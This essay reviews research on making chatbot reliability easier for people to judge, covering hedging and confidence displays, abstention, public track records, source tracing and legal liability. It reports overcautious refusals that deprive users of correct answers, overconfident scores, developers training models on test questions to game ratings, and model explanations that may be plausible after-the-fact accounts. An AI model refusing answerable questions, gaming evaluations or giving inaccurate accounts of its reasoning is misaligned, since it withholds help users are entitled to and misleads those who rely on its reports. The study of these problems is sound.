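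In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested both good and bad hedging. They showed 210 people records of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI system chose one. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge whenever the choice was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

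No real system detects all its errors, so that result is closer to an upper limit. Hedges could do more harm than good when they were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors in this game. Models can be much better at identifying their errors on other tasks. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about 95% of the time.

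Wording that reflects a model's confidence can also make its reliability easier to judge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of ordinary AI answers, and trusted longer explanations more even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence reduced the overestimate and made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

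People and chatbots don't always mean the same thing by the same word. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. Stating the probability as a number would avoid this problem, but people might trust the number too much because it looks precise.

Precision alone didn't have that effect in the experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*. The researchers showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug, with different signs of confidence. Initial trust was lowest when confidence was shown as a percentage, slightly lower than with plain "high" or "low" labels. Marking an answer as high instead of low confidence raised its perceived accuracy by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

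Misunderstanding confidence scores may be a bigger danger. In interviews for the same study, some people thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that a detailed display of an AI's uncertainty can reduce how often people check its answers. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from an older OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw a separate uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning clicked on source links 32% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. Coloring individual words by uncertainty raised agreement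 with the AI from 67% to 73%. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. The model was often overconfident, so people were relying on unreliable scores.

Constant warnings are easier to provide, but experiments with them have had mixed results. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings lowered trust in health chatbots but didn't change people's confidence that they knew when to rely on one. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led students to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people were more likely to move away from an AI's position when it expressed low confidence, which is harmful if the position is correct.

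Uncertainty displays have some support from Li and Steyvers, whose participants learned to correct for overconfident scores once they had seen enough outcomes. Ordinary users rarely see outcomes, so a company should first test whether its scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and then explain what the scores mean.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot that answers "I don't know" avoids a confident falsehood, but an unnecessary refusal deprives someone of a correct answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models otherwise answered normally but marked "Unknown" when given that option. Without the option, the models got about 66% of these questions right, compared with 50% for guessing.

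Whether the models should have answered depends on how much harm a mistake does. At 66% accuracy, answering is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses one point, but not if it loses three.

Models should also decline more often when they lack a correct answer than when they have one. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them decline to answer. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, while ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. The study then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that declining was the only good response. The models declined only about 5 percentage points more often on average. Their refusals mostly reflected each model's general tendency to decline, so they were weak evidence of whether a particular question had a good answer.

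Companies may worry that users will switch to a chatbot that always answers. One solution is to let users choose how sure the system must be before it answers. A person might accept a 60% chance of being right when settling a bet but want 99% when asking about a medicine. This would apply the stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested to ordinary conversations, but the model's confidence would have to be accurate enough to apply the threshold.

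### Public track records

People seem to trust chatbots before they have evidence that they should. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance was high from the first question and fell only when people learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, the AI changed people's beliefs 89% of the time if they had been unsure, and 44% of the time if they had been confident. A public record could supply some of that feedback, although these experiments didn't test one.

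Forethought proposes "reliability tracking" for politicians, pundits and other public figures. Applied to a chatbot, it would work roughly like this:

1. Collect the chatbot's answers, with the date and the version of the model.
2. Take a sample of the claims in them, and sort these into facts, predictions and promises.
3. Have an AI system compare the facts with primary sources, and the predictions and promises with what happened later.
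4. Combine the scores into a rating for each kind of claim and each topic.

Measuring a 5% error rate to within about 2 percentage points takes about 456 checked answers per topic. Few users could check that many, but a testing organization could do it in a day. The organization could then warn voters if a chatbot is reliable on national politics but unreliable on county races.

Some claims are too vague to mark as true or false. Forethought suggests averaging a claim's accuracy over its plausible meanings. For example, "the clinic is open on weekends" could mean Saturdays only or both days. If the clinic is open only on Saturdays, and 70% of readers would understand the claim that way, it would score 0.7. Where the truth is in dispute, the record could mark the topic as controversial or let users choose which sources to trust. Letting users choose would bring back tracking based on plausibility,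 because people would tend to choose sources that agree with them.

The AI system that grades the claims will make mistakes too. If testers know from a sample checked by experts that its verdicts are right with probability v, they can correct for this:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − v)) / (2v − 1)

If a chatbot's measured accuracy is 86% and the grader is right 90% of the time, the chatbot's true accuracy is (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8, or 95%. This correction fails if the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot, which may well happen when both are language models.

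A source could also game its rating by deleting old statements or making only safe, dull ones. Forethought proposes recording those habits as well. An AI developer could also train its model on the test questions, so testers need to keep replacing them.

Forethought's related proposal, "epistemic virtue evals", covers more than accuracy. In a "flip test", testers ask the same question twice but change which side the user or the developer favors, and see whether the answer changes. To check calibration, they could use a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.21 if it always states 70% confidence, and 0.25 if it always states 90%. If developers compete on such scores, overconfidence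 puts them at a disadvantage.

Published rankings already make AI reliability somewhat easier to track. Artificial Analysis lists models by version. Its factual test covers 42 topics, and when the test launched in 2025, no company's models led in all six of its subject areas. But the results are hard to apply to a chatbot that searches the web, or to one whose users see only a product name. Full Fact and NewsGuard test chatbots in conditions closer to everyday use, but on much narrower sets of questions. Marchal and colleagues argue that testers need to go beyond fixed questions and also measure whether a system stays accurate as new information comes in. A record of test results would be most useful if each answer were labeled with the exact version and settings, which users could look up.

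Few people would check an AI system's record, as Forethought expects. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people were least interested in checking the records of the most confident advisors. In the averaging model of the town with the clinic, residents end with a credence of 0.80 in the truth if they give the chatbot a weight of 0.05. If a tenth of them read its record and lower that weight to 0.02, the town ends at only 0.81. If all of them do, it ends at 0.91.

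A record of how reliable AI systems are can help people who never read it. Journalists can report a bad result, and the developer can fix the error for every user. Software can also use the record automatically, for example by sending users with voting questions to an official website when a chatbot does badly on such questions. These indirect uses seem more promising than relying on millions of users to consult a ranking.

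### Tracing claims to their sources

Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from and whether several reports of it have the same origin. With it, a user who heard from six chatbots that Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to sheep could have seen that the story came from a single propaganda network.

Forethought's proposed system would split a document into separate claims, follow the citations for each one, and score the sources. It would also look for circular citations, in which two pages support a claim only by citing each other. Public databases would store the results so that other programs could use them. Errors would build up with each step. If each step is right 95% of the time, five steps in a row are all correct only 77% of the time.

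The measures companies have deployed are much simpler. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can link to sources, but a link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, or to no page at all. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though the support was weak. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* wanted to see the relevant passage next to the claim, which would make weak support easier to notice.

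Karnatak and colleagues would also let users see why the system chose a source. Marchal and colleagues would add an audit trail that records which tools the system used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would change its conclusion. They warn that current models' explanations of their own reasoning can be plausible accounts produced to fit an answer the model had already reached. An audit trail made of such explanations would give users more confident false statements.

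When a model answers from its weights, there may be no source to trace. Forethought would treat any such answer as weak evidence. This would give companies a reason to make answers traceable. Treating untraceable answers this way seems right for news and medicine, though perhaps not for trivia.

### Making someone answerable

Making companies pay for false answers gives them a reason to prevent more, but current law does this only in some cases. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about the airline's fares. But in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim from a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge gave weight to the fact that the journalist who got the answer hadn't believed it, and to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Such general warnings can help protect a company in court even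 if they do little for users.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product but does not count information as one. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a voter who misses an election because an AI system gave the wrong closing time for the polls cannot claim compensation under it. Company policies mostly make users responsible for checking what AI systems tell them. OpenAI, for example, has told users in its terms not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information.

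A law could require companies to correct an error within a set time after someone reports it, starting with subjects that have an official answer, such as voting rules and benefit rates. This duty would be less likely than liability for every error to make companies withdraw useful services or have their chatbots decline too many questions. Companies that store conversations could also notify the people who received the wrong answer, much as carmakers contact the owners of cars with a faulty part.
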